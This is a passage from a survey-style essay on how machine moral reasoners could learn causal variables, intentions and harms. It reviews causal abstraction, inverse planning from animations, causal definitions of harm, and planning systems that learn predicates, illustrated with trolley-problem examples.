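We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the coarse model with it. In the platform example, the platform collapses under both methods. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the two methods agree for every permitted intervention. Total cholesterol, in the first example, fails this test because two interventions with different results are both translated as "set the total to medium".

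*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* calls this relation an exact transformation and applies it to probabilities, so both routes must give the same distribution. Beckers and Halpern objected in 2019 that a lucky choice of probabilities could hide a mismatch between the models' mechanisms. Their stricter version, the uniform transformation, requires that for every choice of probabilities for the detailed model's background factors, some choice for the coarse model's background factors makes the two models agree.

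If a person of the same weight replaces the 70-kilogram crate, the total weight is still a perfect abstraction for predicting what the platform does, but it doesn't show whether a person or a crate falls. A coarse model can therefore pass the test and still omit the fact that matters most to a moral reasoner. One remedy is to keep both levels. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) puts total cholesterol and its components in a single model, and treats fixed relations, such as that between Celsius and Fahrenheit, as constraints separate from the causal equations. A moral model could similarly contain "injury" alongside particular kinds of injury.

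### Getting answers from a lossy variable

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with coarse variables that fail the test. In its example, an insurance company offers two cheap plans, a good one under which 90% of claims succeed and a bad one under which 10% do, so "give the customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a random choice between the two plans, in the same proportions as the customer's company normally offers them. A reputable company sells the good plan four times as often as the bad one, so the probability of a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If a company instead sells the bad plan four times as often, the probability is 0.26.

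They prove that, given the full detailed model and a suitable way of grouping its values, an algorithm can build a coarse model that gives consistent answers, in this averaged sense, to all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. Usually nobody has the detailed model, so they also show how to correct the coarse causal graph. In the example, they add an arrow from the company to the success of the claim, because the company's identity gives information about which cheap plan the customer has. Determining whether a question can be answered from the data is then an ordinary identification problem on the corrected graph. In tests on images of coloured digits, a model with the corrected graph became more accurate with more data, while one with the uncorrected graph could not learn the right answer. Their method could also reproduce images from a one-bit representation, where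 an earlier method needed 16 numbers.

Averaging can mislead a moral reasoner, though it makes sense for an insurance analyst who wants to know what cheap plans usually do. Suppose that, of the people injured at the bridge without being pushed, the trolley hit nine out of ten and the tenth fell on the stairs. The value of J = 1 without the push is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5. This is less than the 4 that pushing achieves, so a few falls unrelated to this push reverse the program's verdict, and it classifies the injury as one the bystander did not intend.

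The graph correction creates another difficulty. In the detailed push model, the push stops the trolley only by causing the hit. If the coarse variable J replaces the hit, Xia and Bareinboim's rule adds an arrow from the push to the stopping of the trolley, because knowing about the push helps to tell a hit from a fall. The arrow correctly records lost information, but a program that identifies means by following arrows would find a route to the rescue that avoids the injury, and might classify the injury as only partly a means.

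### Learning a coarse model without a proposal

In most uses of causal abstraction, a person proposes a coarse model and then tests it. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the coarse model from detailed measurements, such as the activity of genes or neurons. They assume the measured variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If ten neurons each affect the same ten others, the detailed graph has 100 arrows, and placing one factor between the two groups reduces this to 20.

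They prove four main results:

1. If the factors are known, the model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the detailed one.
2. If every factor has at least one measured variable that feeds only into it, and another that depends on it alone, then the detailed graph determines how the factors connect to the measurements, except for the order of the factors. They call these special variables anchors.
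3. If each factor is also a weighted sum of its measured causes, its values are determined up to scale and zero point.
4. If the learned mechanisms are smooth enough, a better fit to the data guarantees a smaller limit on the disagreement between the two levels.

In simulations where the variables should in theory be recoverable up to scale and zero point, the average MCC was 0.83, though results varied considerably between examples. Saulus and colleagues also trained five small neural networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors among each network's 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 was much harder to find, scoring 0.32 on a measure that also allows curved relationships. Low agreement might mean that the method failed or that the network used another strategy, and these tests cannot distinguish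 between the two.

Someone still has to tell the learner how many factors there are, and the second and third results again assume one true factor model. The approach would also need adapting for cameras, because the pixels of an image, unlike neurons, do not affect one another. Even a perfect abstraction of a street scene would be the most compact summary of whatever influences the rest of the scene, so it might well include a factor for a large van before one for a child's broken wrist.

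### Starting from a harm

Another approach is to choose an outcome first and then learn the variables that affect it. Saulus and colleagues describe two relevant lines of work. Causal feature learning, which includes the 2015 work of Chalupka and colleagues on visual causes, searches for large-scale causes and effects in detailed observations. The targeted reduction method of Kekić and colleagues (2024) uses data from interventions to build a small causal model around one known variable of interest.

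The cholesterol table shows why the chosen outcome matters. Suppose we put two blood states in the same group if producing either one gives the same risk. For heart disease in the second example, this gives three groups: low, medium and high total cholesterol. In the first example all four risks differ, so there are four groups, and they don't correspond to levels of total cholesterol. For the illness that depends only on HDL, there are two groups.

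If the outcome were a measured harm, such as admission to hospital, a learner might discover useful causes that nobody had thought to list, like a loose handrail, which would be an advantage over a hand-written model. However, if trolley hits and falls on the stairs lead to hospital equally often, the learner is likely to merge them, which brings back the ambiguous J. Adding the survival of the five as a second target would separate them, because only the hit stops the trolley. The targets therefore have to include benefits as well as harms.

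The variables also have to include every kind of harm that matters. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck. A normal push doesn't open it but a hard push does, so a variable with two values, hard push or not, is enough to predict whether the door opens. But he has forgotten to turn off a burglar alarm that any push sets off. The two-valued variable does not distinguish a normal push from no push, so it cannot predict whether the alarm goes off.

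A system that learns only what puts people in hospital would also have no reason to distinguish a robot that tells the truth from one that lies, as the care robot did, or a private conversation from one that a stranger overhears. Adding another harm later may require learning the variables again from the original recordings, because the existing variables don't contain the missing distinction. The omission would be hard to notice, because the system could still predict hospital admissions perfectly.

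### Could moral relevance emerge from training?

The literature on variable choice contains little direct argument about whether people must supply the morally relevant variables, but its results bear on the question. The case that they must starts with the person and the crate, which have the same effect on the platform, so no criterion based only on that effect can separate them. More general criteria may not help much either. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that Woodward's account puts too few constraints on variables, and so either cannot favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or goes too far in recommending them. If we cannot use a theory of good explanation to choose the right level for biology or economics, we should not expect to find the right one for ethics that way.

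Some morally important facts affect almost everything that happens next. A dead person no longer walks or speaks, so a system that predicts people's behaviour over long periods would probably learn to distinguish the living from the dead without any instruction. It seems plausible that it would also learn to recognise serious injury, but much less plausible that it would recognise pain that someone hides or a betrayal that the victim never discovers, because these may leave no visible trace.

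Human data could fill part of this gap. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected what they called a cause, even when nobody disagreed about the equations. Descriptions of accidents therefore reflect what people think matters, and a system trained on enough of them might learn variables for lies and betrayals without being given a list of them. People would still determine what is morally relevant, but through their descriptions, and the system could learn their prejudices too. If people rarely mention a kind of victim, such as an animal on the track, training would do little to make the system form a variable for that victim's suffering.

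## Can intention and harm be read off what is observed?

Suppose two bystanders, Nora and Victor, face the same trolley on different days. Each sees five people on the main track and a worker on the side track, and each turns the switch. Nora wants to save the five and regrets the worker's death. Victor hates the worker and does not care about the five. The same equations (S = A, G = S and H = S) describe both events, and every intervention on the track has the same result in both. So even a perfect causal model of the scene is the same for both bystanders, although the doctrine of double effect can permit Nora's act and forbids Victor's.

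The formal definitions of intention can tell them apart only if someone supplies the agent's beliefs and utilities. A machine with a camera would have to infer these from behaviour. People do this readily, even from very simple animations, and psychologists have modelled how.

### Moral judgements of moving shapes

In *Moral Kinematics*, Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012) linked moral judgements to physical features of an event, such as distance, contact and velocity. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) doubt that people base moral judgements directly on such features. They propose that people use the features to infer what the agent wanted and what their action caused.

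Their animations show a blue agent, a green patient and a red fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who cannot see it, but not the agent, who can. Sosa and colleagues assume that an agent weighs the reward from an outcome, R, against the physical effort, C, so that its utility is U = R − C. On this assumption, an agent that works hard to bring about a harm must have expected a large reward from it. The model therefore adds up the force the agent exerts over time and predicts that people will judge the agent more harshly when the total is higher. The published version also includes the agent's causal role in the outcome.

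In Experiment 1, 46 people watched 11 pairs of clips based on those of Iliev and colleagues and said which clip in each pair was worse. They chose the clip with more effort 79% of the time, and a majority did so for 10 of the 11 pairs. For the remaining pair, only 26% did, close to the 25% in the original study, so the model does not account for something that people agree on.

In Experiment 2, 42 people rated the agent's effort in 17 clips on a scale from 0 to 100, and 41 others rated how bad its behaviour was. Experiment 3 used 20 clips and 233 people, of whom 24 failed an attention check. Separate groups rated effort, causality, responsibility and badness. The table shows the correlations between different sets of predictors and the average judgement for each clip.

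| Predictors | Experiment 2, badness | Experiment 3, responsibility | Experiment 3, badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Causality | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Effort and causality | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Eight visual features | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The visual features, which include the distance travelled and whether the agent moves, match the average judgements at least as well as effort and causality do. But the visual-feature account has nine adjustable numbers instead of two or three, so it can also fit noise in the data. Predicting judgements left out of the fitting is a fairer test. The two accounts did this about equally well in Experiment 2, but effort and causality did clearly better in Experiment 3. Experiment 3 is also the better test because its clips separated effort from causality more. The model's values for the two correlated at 0.38, compared with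 0.63 in Experiment 2.

The test was not quite even, because the analysis let each person weigh effort and causality differently but gave everyone the same weights for the visual features. Fits to individual participants avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. In Experiment 2, the visual features gave the best fit for 18 of 41 people, more than any other account. In Experiment 3, they gave the best fit for only 6 of the 52 people who rated badness, while effort alone was best for 30.

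The support for the simulated physics is weaker than it appears from the table. The table's effort values, and its causality values for Experiment 3, are ratings by other participants. The effort that the model computed from the simulation matched people's effort ratings well, with correlations of about 0.9, but its correlation with badness was only 0.72 in both experiments. In Experiment 2, whether the agent moved correlated more strongly with badness, at 0.92.

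### What the model was given

None of these variables was learned from images. Sosa and colleagues generated the scenes with a physics engine, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Sosa's published code contains hand-written definitions of the agents and scenes, and computes even the visual features from the simulator's data rather than from pixels. The researchers also decided which shape was the agent and which was the patient, and that fire is bad for the patient.

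They supplied part of the intention too. The model counts only the effort that goes towards the harm, so if an agent runs in circles before attacking, the circles don't count. Someone must therefore already know which movements served which goal. That is easy when the agent has a single goal, but harder in the switch case. Suppose turning the switch takes 10 units of effort. Nora gains 12 from the rescue and loses 1 from the worker's death, while Victor gains nothing from the rescue and 11 from the death. Both total 11, so both find the effort worthwhile. The effort shows that the two rewards add up to at least 10, but not how much comes from each, which we would need to know to tell an aim from a side effect.

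### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Inverse planning is a more general method for inferring goals. The observer assumes that agents choose actions that serve their goals well, calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each possible goal, and applies Bayes' rule, so goals that would make the behaviour sensible become more probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescuer turns the switch with probability 0.9 if the five are in danger and 0.1 otherwise. A killer turns it with probability 0.9 if the worker is on the side track and 0.1 otherwise. An observer initially thinks a bystander is equally likely to be either. In the original case both would turn the switch with probability 0.9, so seeing it turned leaves the odds at 50:50. If the side track is empty and the bystander turns the switch anyway, the probability that the bystander is a rescuer rises to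 90%. If the same bystander later leaves the switch alone when only the worker is in reach of the trolley, it rises to about 99%.

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, tested inverse planning on PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of a famous 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Two trapezoids of different sizes and strengths move among walls, circular objects and four coloured landmarks. Each trapezoid has one of 36 goals, such as taking the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping the other agent away from a landmark. The pairs of goals fall into these types:

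- Collaborative: the agents share a goal.
- Independent: their goals differ but do not conflict.
- Competing: they have conflicting goals for the same object.
- Opposing: one agent's goal is to stop the other from reaching its own.

Their model, SIMPLE, infers the goals as follows:

1. It guesses each agent's goal, strength and attitude to the other agent.
2. A planner chooses actions that suit the guess, and a physics engine calculates the resulting movements.
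3. The program compares the simulated paths with the observed ones. If D is the total distance between them, the likelihood of the guess is e^(−0.05D). A guess with D = 20 is thus about seven times as likely as one with D = 60.
4. It picks a short stretch of the animation, usually one where the simulation went badly wrong, and uses it to propose a better guess.

The program works on 15 guesses at once and repeats the process six times. It then adds up the probabilities of all the guesses that contain the same goal.

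### How SIMPLE compares with people and neural networks

Ying and colleagues asked 200 people to judge 100 of the animations. The participants identified the goal correctly 78% of the time and the relation (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time. SIMPLE was the most accurate model. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's on relations, or on goals in three of the four types of scene. Its probabilities correlated with the spread of human answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while every other model's correlations were below 0.6.

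Those other models included SocialGNN, a neural network trained on PHASE animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025. Another was a version of inverse planning without physics, which received as input only facts such as "the agent is touching the circle". In independent scenes it often correctly labeled the relation as neutral, but it identified only 35% of the goals.

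SIMPLE had considerable advantages. It was given the exact path of every body instead of video, along with the list of possible goals, and it seems to have used the same kind of simulator that produced the animations. Ying and colleagues say that it needs no training, although a small network trained on PHASE provides its estimates of strength. The results show that inverse planning works well when the observer has nearly the right model of the agents and their world, but not that a machine could learn such a model from pixels or that newer neural networks would fail.

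### Where SIMPLE confuses a side effect with an aim

SIMPLE did worst on competing scenes, where it identified 59% of the goals and people identified 76%. It often classified these scenes as opposing or independent. In one scene, both agents want the blue circle and the green agent finally steals it from the red one. SIMPLE assigned substantial probability to the hypothesis that the green agent's goal was to hinder the red one.

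This error matters because the difference between competing and opposing resembles the one between Nora and Victor. A competing agent wants the circle, and the other agent's failure is a side effect of getting it, whereas an opposing agent wants the other to fail. A moral reasoner that relied on SIMPLE's output could blame the green agent for an aim it didn't have.

The error does not show up in the scores for relations. SIMPLE got 91% of relations right in competing scenes, because competing and opposing agents both count as adversarial. SocialGNN made a different error and got none right. It often classified two agents pulling the same circle in different directions as partners, because they move together.

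Ying and colleagues explain that goals become hard to tell apart once two agents are in contact. If one agent blocks another, for instance, the blocked agent's destination may be unclear. The agents' movements before contact often reveal more about their goals. An observer who sees only the moment of harm may therefore miss the best evidence about intention.

### What would identify an aim?

An intention can be treated as a latent variable, like the speed of a trolley, but a single clip of the switch doesn't determine it. Nora and Victor produce the same video from different states of mind, so no encoder can tell their intentions apart, however much footage of this kind it receives.

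The situation has to vary. Suppose a learner sees a bystander in several situations, and the bystander's aims and beliefs stay the same. The table shows what three kinds of bystander would do with the switch if they always acted on their aims.

| People in danger if the trolley reaches them | Wants to save the five, accepts the worker's death | Wants the worker dead | Wants to save the five, has not noticed the worker |
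|---|---|---|---|
| Five and worker | Turns it | Turns it | Turns it |
| Five only | Turns it | Leaves it | Turns it |
| Worker only | Leaves it | Turns it | Leaves it |
| Nobody | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Removing the five or the worker distinguishes the rescuers from the killer. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues test for intention by removing nodes from a diagram until the decision changes, and this is the same test applied to behaviour. The removals also resemble the single-variable interventions that many identifiability theorems require.

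But the two rescuers behave alike in every row. A horn that would clear the track without hurting anyone could help separate them. If sounding it takes a little more effort than turning the switch, a rescuer who knows about the worker and cares would sound it. A rescuer who hasn't noticed the worker, or who has noticed but doesn't care, would not, so the test can't distinguish ignorance from indifference.

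The problem arises because a choice depends on both beliefs and values. Someone who thinks the worker has a 10% chance of dying, and counts a death as −50, expects a loss of 5. Someone who is certain that the worker will die, and counts a death as only −5, expects the same loss, so both will make the same choice whatever the benefit. If an announcement convinces both of them that the worker is trapped and will die, the first person's expected loss rises to 50 and the second's stays at 5. A learner can use this difference only if it has information on how the announcement affected their beliefs.

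An agent's gaze is often the most useful clue to its beliefs. *Priming Children’s Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* used ten-second cartoons in which a character on a swing hits a passer-by. In the aggressive version, the character looks at the road as the victim approaches and then starts swinging again. In the accidental version, he looks for just as long, but the road is empty. Both versions end with the same kind of collision, so a recording that begins when the swing moves would omit the look that distinguishes them.

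Inverse planning also assumes that people act sensibly. If a bystander means to save the five but misreads the switch and sends the trolley towards them, the method will tend to infer that he wanted them dead, unless the model allows for such mistakes. But the more mistakes the model allows for, the more goals fit the same behaviour. The data alone cannot determine how much error to allow, since clumsiness and malice may produce the same movement.

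### Could a learner discover intentions by itself?

Intention could in principle be learned as a latent variable if the recordings contained enough agents in enough situations. None of the causal representation learning methods described earlier is designed to learn it. They treat actions as inputs or interventions, but learning intention would require explaining why an agent chose the action.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests whether a model understands agents' preferences, the efficiency of their actions, hidden obstacles, and trade-offs between effort and reward. They concluded that a model needs representations of how agents plan, either learned or built in, to match people. SIMPLE has them built in. A model that learned them would still return an unlabelled variable, and someone would have to determine which of its values means "wants the worker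 dead".

Collecting the right variation is hard when the agent is human, because researchers can't repeatedly put people in situations where they might kill someone. It is easier when the agent is a program, because researchers can copy it, remove the worker from a simulated scene and see whether it still turns the switch. If the program behaves in the simulation as it would in reality, this shows what the decision depends on, even if nobody can interpret the program's internal variables. A planner with an explicit goal is easier still, because the reasoner can read the goal directly.

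### When is a change in the body a harm?

Knowing what an agent wanted is of little use without knowing whether the outcome was bad for anyone. A camera can record a surgeon removing a leg, but whether this harms the patient depends on how good life is without the leg and what would have happened without the surgery.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a definition that uses causal models. Roughly, an act harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

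- The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused an outcome that is worse for the person than another outcome would have been.
- The outcome falls below a default level of utility, which represents what the person could normally expect.

Suppose that for this patient full health has a utility of 1, life without the leg 0.6 and death 0, and that the default is 1. If the only alternative was letting the patient die of an infection, the operation caused a utility of 0.6 instead of 0, so it was not a harm. If a drug would have cured the infection, the operation caused a utility of 0.6 instead of 1, so it harmed the patient. The video of the operation could be the same in both cases.

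The default prevents every missed benefit from counting as a harm. Walking past a stranger without giving him £100 leaves him worse off than a gift would have, but no worse off than he could expect to be. If the £100 is wages he is owed, the default is higher and keeping the money harms him. A learned model might supply the causal part of this definition, such as what the drug would have done, but the utilities and the default have to come from elsewhere.

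### Learning the label from people

Human judgement is an obvious source. HERA's learning scheme, described earlier, already infers what is good or bad from praise and condemnation. But people's moral reactions combine several of the variables that a double-effect reasoner needs to keep separate.

In Experiment 3 of Sosa and colleagues, ratings of badness correlated at 0.94 with the agent's effort but at only 0.22 with how much the agent caused the outcome. A network trained to predict those ratings could do well by learning a variable for effort and ignoring the injury. If it were trained on responsibility ratings instead, it would learn a mixture of effort and causality. Neither variable would measure harm, even though badness and responsibility ratings both sound like suitable labels for it.

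Kupfer and colleagues (2026) explain in the review *Mental states* that people demand stronger evidence about someone's state of mind before blaming or punishing than before praising, because blame and punishment do harm and can provoke retaliation. Praise carries less risk and depends more on actions and outcomes. A robot that learned values from what people condemn might therefore fail to count accidental injuries as bad, because people often excuse whoever caused them. People can also approve of an act and disapprove of the person who did it, so a label has to specify whether it applies to the act or the person.

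A better question for labellers would leave out the agent. Researchers could show them only the patient before and after the event and ask how much better or worse off the patient is, or ask the patient directly. A learner could then estimate utilities from the answers, and researchers could use a causal definition of harm to compare the actual outcome with the alternatives. Labellers would not have to imagine what would have happened without the operation. Researchers would still have to choose the default separately, because laws and customs entitle an employee, a patient and a stranger to different things.

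## Has a learned representation been connected to a system that reasons about effects?

Several systems learn part of what a double-effect reasoner needs and use it to choose actions, but none of those described below runs a double-effect test on variables it learned. Some start with a complete causal graph that a person drew, and others start with little more than a robot's basic skills.

### A camper and a pyromaniac

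In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau trains an agent on a story about camping in a dry forest. The agent gains 10 points for lighting a campfire in a safe place and 20 for lighting it in an unsafe place that is easier to reach. It loses 100 points if the forest burns down. An unsafe campfire burns down the forest, but a pyromaniac will eventually do so anyway. The agent therefore ends with −90 points if it camps safely and −80 if it camps unsafely. Q-learning, a standard method for finding the actions that bring the most reward, learns to camp unsafely.

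Herlau's agent loses points for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame. When the forest burns, the program finds the actual causes in a causal model, gives each a blame factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the loss of 100 points by the highest factor. Under a but-for test, the agent would not be to blame, because the forest burns with or without the unsafe campfire. Herlau's definition of actual causation allows the program to test the case in which the pyromaniac did nothing, where whether the forest burns depends on the campfire. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition holds other variables at their actual values, so if both fires had been lit, the campfire would count only as part of a joint cause.

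The blame factor measures how much an action brings an event forward. If a fire would start after 1 step with the agent's actual action, but after 10 steps if the agent did its best to delay it, the factor is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Comparing only probabilities would be misleading because the story ends when the forest burns. If the agent burns the forest first, the pyromaniac never gets to act, so the agent would seem to control what the pyromaniac does.

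The trained agents camped safely and earned an average return of −90.008, compared with −80.000 for Q-learning. They assigned blame of 0.989 to their own unsafe campfire and 0.002 to the pyromaniac's fire. When actions sometimes had no effect, blame for the campfire fell to 0.741, but the agents still camped safely.

The agents learned how soon each cause would follow from their actions. Herlau supplied the variables, the graph and the rule that turns game states into values for the graph's background factors. The method does not test whether harm is used as a means to an end, and Herlau leaves intention to future work. It would assign blame to a bystander who turns the switch for the worker's death, and to one who pushes the other person for that person's death, because each act is an actual cause of a death.

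### A penalty without a list of effects

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) do without a list of harms. They use tasks that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced to measure how well agents avoid side effects. The tasks take place on a grid where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for jobs such as building grey patterns in marked areas, and its reward does not depend on whether it destroys fragile green patterns on the way.

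The method works as follows:

1. The agent moves at random and collects 100,000 game screens. A variational autoencoder learns to summarize each screen as a single number.
2. The program treats this number as a reward and learns how much of it the agent could collect in future after taking each action. This amount is called Q.
3. The agent learns its real task, but loses points when an action changes Q compared with doing nothing.

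In step 3, the agent's reward for action a is R(a) − λ × |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|, where R is the ordinary reward and λ scales the penalty. Suppose an action that destroys a green pattern earns 0.3 points and leaves Q at 3, while doing nothing would leave it at 8. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is −0.2, so the agent does better by leaving the pattern alone.

The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning method without the penalty.

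| Task | Damage to green patterns | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | More |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Fewer |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% more |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty for every changed cell prevented more damage in the second and fourth tasks. But it usually left the agent with no points when new cells appeared at random, because the scene changed no matter what the agent did.

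Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary number works as a goal because destroying something reduces what an agent could achieve under many different goals, so almost any goal can reveal the damage. They could not explain why using four or eight arbitrary goals gave worse results than using one. They tested the agents in the same environments used for training. Only the summary number came from images, and the rest of the learning used the game's internal state.

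Such a penalty could discourage harms that nobody had thought to list, especially irreversible ones. But it is a poor basis for a moral verdict because it also penalizes improvements. Saving five people changes what is possible afterwards, just as killing them does. The penalty would also be about the same for the switch and the push if both led to the same outcomes, because it does not depend on how an outcome came about.

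### Symbols that follow from a robot's skills

A robot that plans several steps ahead needs to know the effects of each action. Planning researchers have long supplied this information by hand, as symbols such as "the door is open". In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez showed that symbols for the preconditions and effects of a robot's actions are necessary and sufficient for planning. Their 2018 paper, *From Skills to Symbols*, developed this into a method that constructs the symbols from a given collection of high-level actions.

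A precondition is the set of states in which the robot can carry out an action, and an effect is the set of states in which the action can end. For example, suppose that opening a door always ends in state 3 or 4, and that the robot can walk through the doorway from state 3, 4 or 5. The plan "open the door, then walk through" will always work, because the robot can walk through from either state in which the first action can end.

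Whoever gives the robot its skills also determines its symbols, which is one answer to the question of who chooses the variables. But a planner may need only one symbol for everything that turning the switch brings about, including the diversion, the hit and the rescue. That symbol is enough to check whether a plan will work, but not to remove the hit and keep the rest. *Learning Portable Representations* criticizes the 2018 framework for tying its symbols to the task in which the robot learned them.

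### Predicates proposed by a pretrained model

Newer systems get their symbols partly from pretrained models. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to invent predicates, which are true-or-false statements about particular objects. Each predicate is written as a short Python program that can query the vision-language model. For example, the program for "the robot is holding the block" first checks whether the robot's fingers are open. If they are, it returns false. Otherwise, it crops the camera image to the robot and the block and queries the model.

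The robot learns in a loop:

1. It tries to solve training tasks with its current predicates.
2. The vision-language model examines cases where a skill succeeded or failed, and images from before and after successful actions. It then writes new predicates.
3. The program keeps a small set of predicates that predicts well when each skill will work.
4. For each skill, it learns which predicates must be true beforehand and which ones the skill makes true or false.

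In one coffee-making run, the robot started with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds. It kept 9 of the 46 predicates that the model had proposed. Across five simulated environments, the system solved nearly all the test tasks, which involved more objects than the training tasks. It did about as well as a planner with human-designed predicates.

The coffee task also shows how failures help separate a cause from something that only accompanies it. If a robot practises with a single cup, the pot is always in the coffee machine just before a successful pour. A simpler learning method makes this a requirement for pouring, so a robot filling several cups keeps putting the pot back between pours. VisualPredicator also uses the attempts in which nothing came out, and learns that the pot only has to contain coffee.

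The output is close to what Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's reasoner takes as input, which is a list of the facts that are started and ended. The predicates also have readable names, unlike latent variables. Someone would still have to supply utilities, prohibitions and intentions.

However, a model can propose a sensible predicate without being able to recognize when it is true. It might propose "the person is injured" long before it can recognize every injury. In the coffee task, the vision-language model could not reliably tell whether the jug was full, so Liang and colleagues had to supply that predicate. In another task, it proposed predicates for wood and metal but could not tell the two kinds of block apart. Switching to black and white blocks did not help, and they eventually used red and green ones. Newer models may well do better, and Liang and colleagues expected better results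 on real images than on crude simulated ones.

The preference for a small set of predicates is also a problem. If an injury to a bystander never affects whether the robot's skills work or its goals succeed, a predicate for the injury adds complexity without improving the predictions. The preference therefore favors discarding that predicate, even if the vision-language model proposed it.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) also uses pretrained vision-language models to learn predicates from images, and includes some tests in the real world.

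### Processes that continue without the robot

VisualPredicator assumes that an action's effects are immediate, but a trolley keeps rolling after the bystander turns the switch. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds processes that the robot can start but does not control. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must hold throughout, an effect, a strength and a range of possible delays. For example, a jug under a running tap becomes full after some time if the tap stays on and the jug stays in place.

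To learn these processes, the program first sets aside every change that the robot's own actions explain. It groups the remaining changes by effect and asks a language model which conditions might have led to each effect. This narrows the search, since there can be as many as 2⁵⁰ sets of conditions to consider for one process. The program then scores the suggestions by how well they fit the recordings, with a penalty for complexity. It needs this check because the language model's suggestions are less reliable in unfamiliar environments.

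After one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of practice, the system solved nearly all the test tasks in three simulated environments and over 80% in the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025, did poorly in all five when it had to plan directly without demonstrations.

A model of this kind could support the means test. The push case might contain these processes:

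- If a person is on the track in front of a rolling trolley, the trolley hits the person after 2 steps.
- If the trolley hits the person, it stops after 1 step.
- If the trolley keeps rolling on the main track for 4 steps, it hits the five.

With all three processes running, the trolley stops after 3 steps and the five survive. If a program blocks the hit but keeps the push, the trolley rolls on and reaches the five at step 4. In the switch case, blocking the hit leaves the trolley on the side track, so the five survive. The model therefore gives the right answer in both cases, but ExoPredicator uses its models only for planning, so this application is untested.

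The system also allows at most one such process for each effect, which is a serious restriction for moral reasoning. In the earlier example of the helper with a crate, two events could stop the trolley. ExoPredicator could not represent both as separate causes, although it might invent a broader predicate such as "something heavy is in the way". A similar problem occurred when a robot had to boil water without spilling any. A spill is the nearest thing to a harm in these tests. The system learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is already full.

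ExoPredicator also had help with perception beyond its pretrained models. In the experiments, it received all the object features it needed to evaluate any relevant predicate, so it did not have to find them in images.

The language model is instructed to identify conditions that must hold to prevent failure, even if the demonstration contains no failure, so it can draw on general knowledge about what tends to go wrong. The same approach might produce a list of possible harms without anyone suffering them first, but a person would still have to ask for harms to people as well as task failures.

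### A language model that consults a causal model

The systems for learning predicates are not guaranteed to recover the true causal variables. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) uses causal representation learning, including the BISCUIT method described earlier, to learn a world model, which it connects to a language model. The aim is to correct the language model's causal knowledge, which comes from text and may be incomplete, wrong or unsuitable for a particular environment.

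The causal world model learns how the environment changes when the agent acts. The framework links the world model's variables to descriptions in ordinary language, so the language model can propose an action in words and receive a description of the predicted result. The language model can then compare several plans before the agent acts.

In their experiments, this combination planned better than language models that reasoned without the causal model, and the advantage was greatest for long plans. Small errors matter more in long plans because they accumulate. A predictor that is right about each step with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, gets eight steps in a row right only 43% of the time, compared with 85% if the probability is 0.98.

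Gkountouras and colleagues used fairly simple environments and needed labelled causal variables. They leave removing the need for labels to future work. For a moral reasoner, somebody must therefore already have identified the harm and labelled examples of it. The language model also uses the world model only to predict the results of the agent's actions. For the means test, the world model would have to predict the results of changing the harm variable directly, even if none of the agent's actions can do that.

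*Causal-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) also combines a language model with a causal model. Its system updates the causal model from feedback and uses it to guide a learning agent through 22 tasks in an open-world game. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of language-model systems for causal reasoning, still lists learning causal world models with help from language models as future work.

### Do capable agents already contain a causal model?

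*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. A moral reasoner might be able to extract that model from such an agent instead of learning a new one.

The proof works because an agent's choices can reveal its knowledge of probabilities. Suppose a spectator has to guess whether the five people on the track will survive. With probability q, an experimenter protects them with a perfect barrier. Otherwise the experimenter jams the switch, and they survive with some probability p. The spectator knows about this arrangement and should guess "survive" if q + (1 − q)p is greater than 0.5. If a spectator who always guesses optimally changes from "die" to "survive" when q reaches 0.2, then p must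 be 0.375. By making many such interventions on different variables, the experimenter can work out how the variables affect one another.

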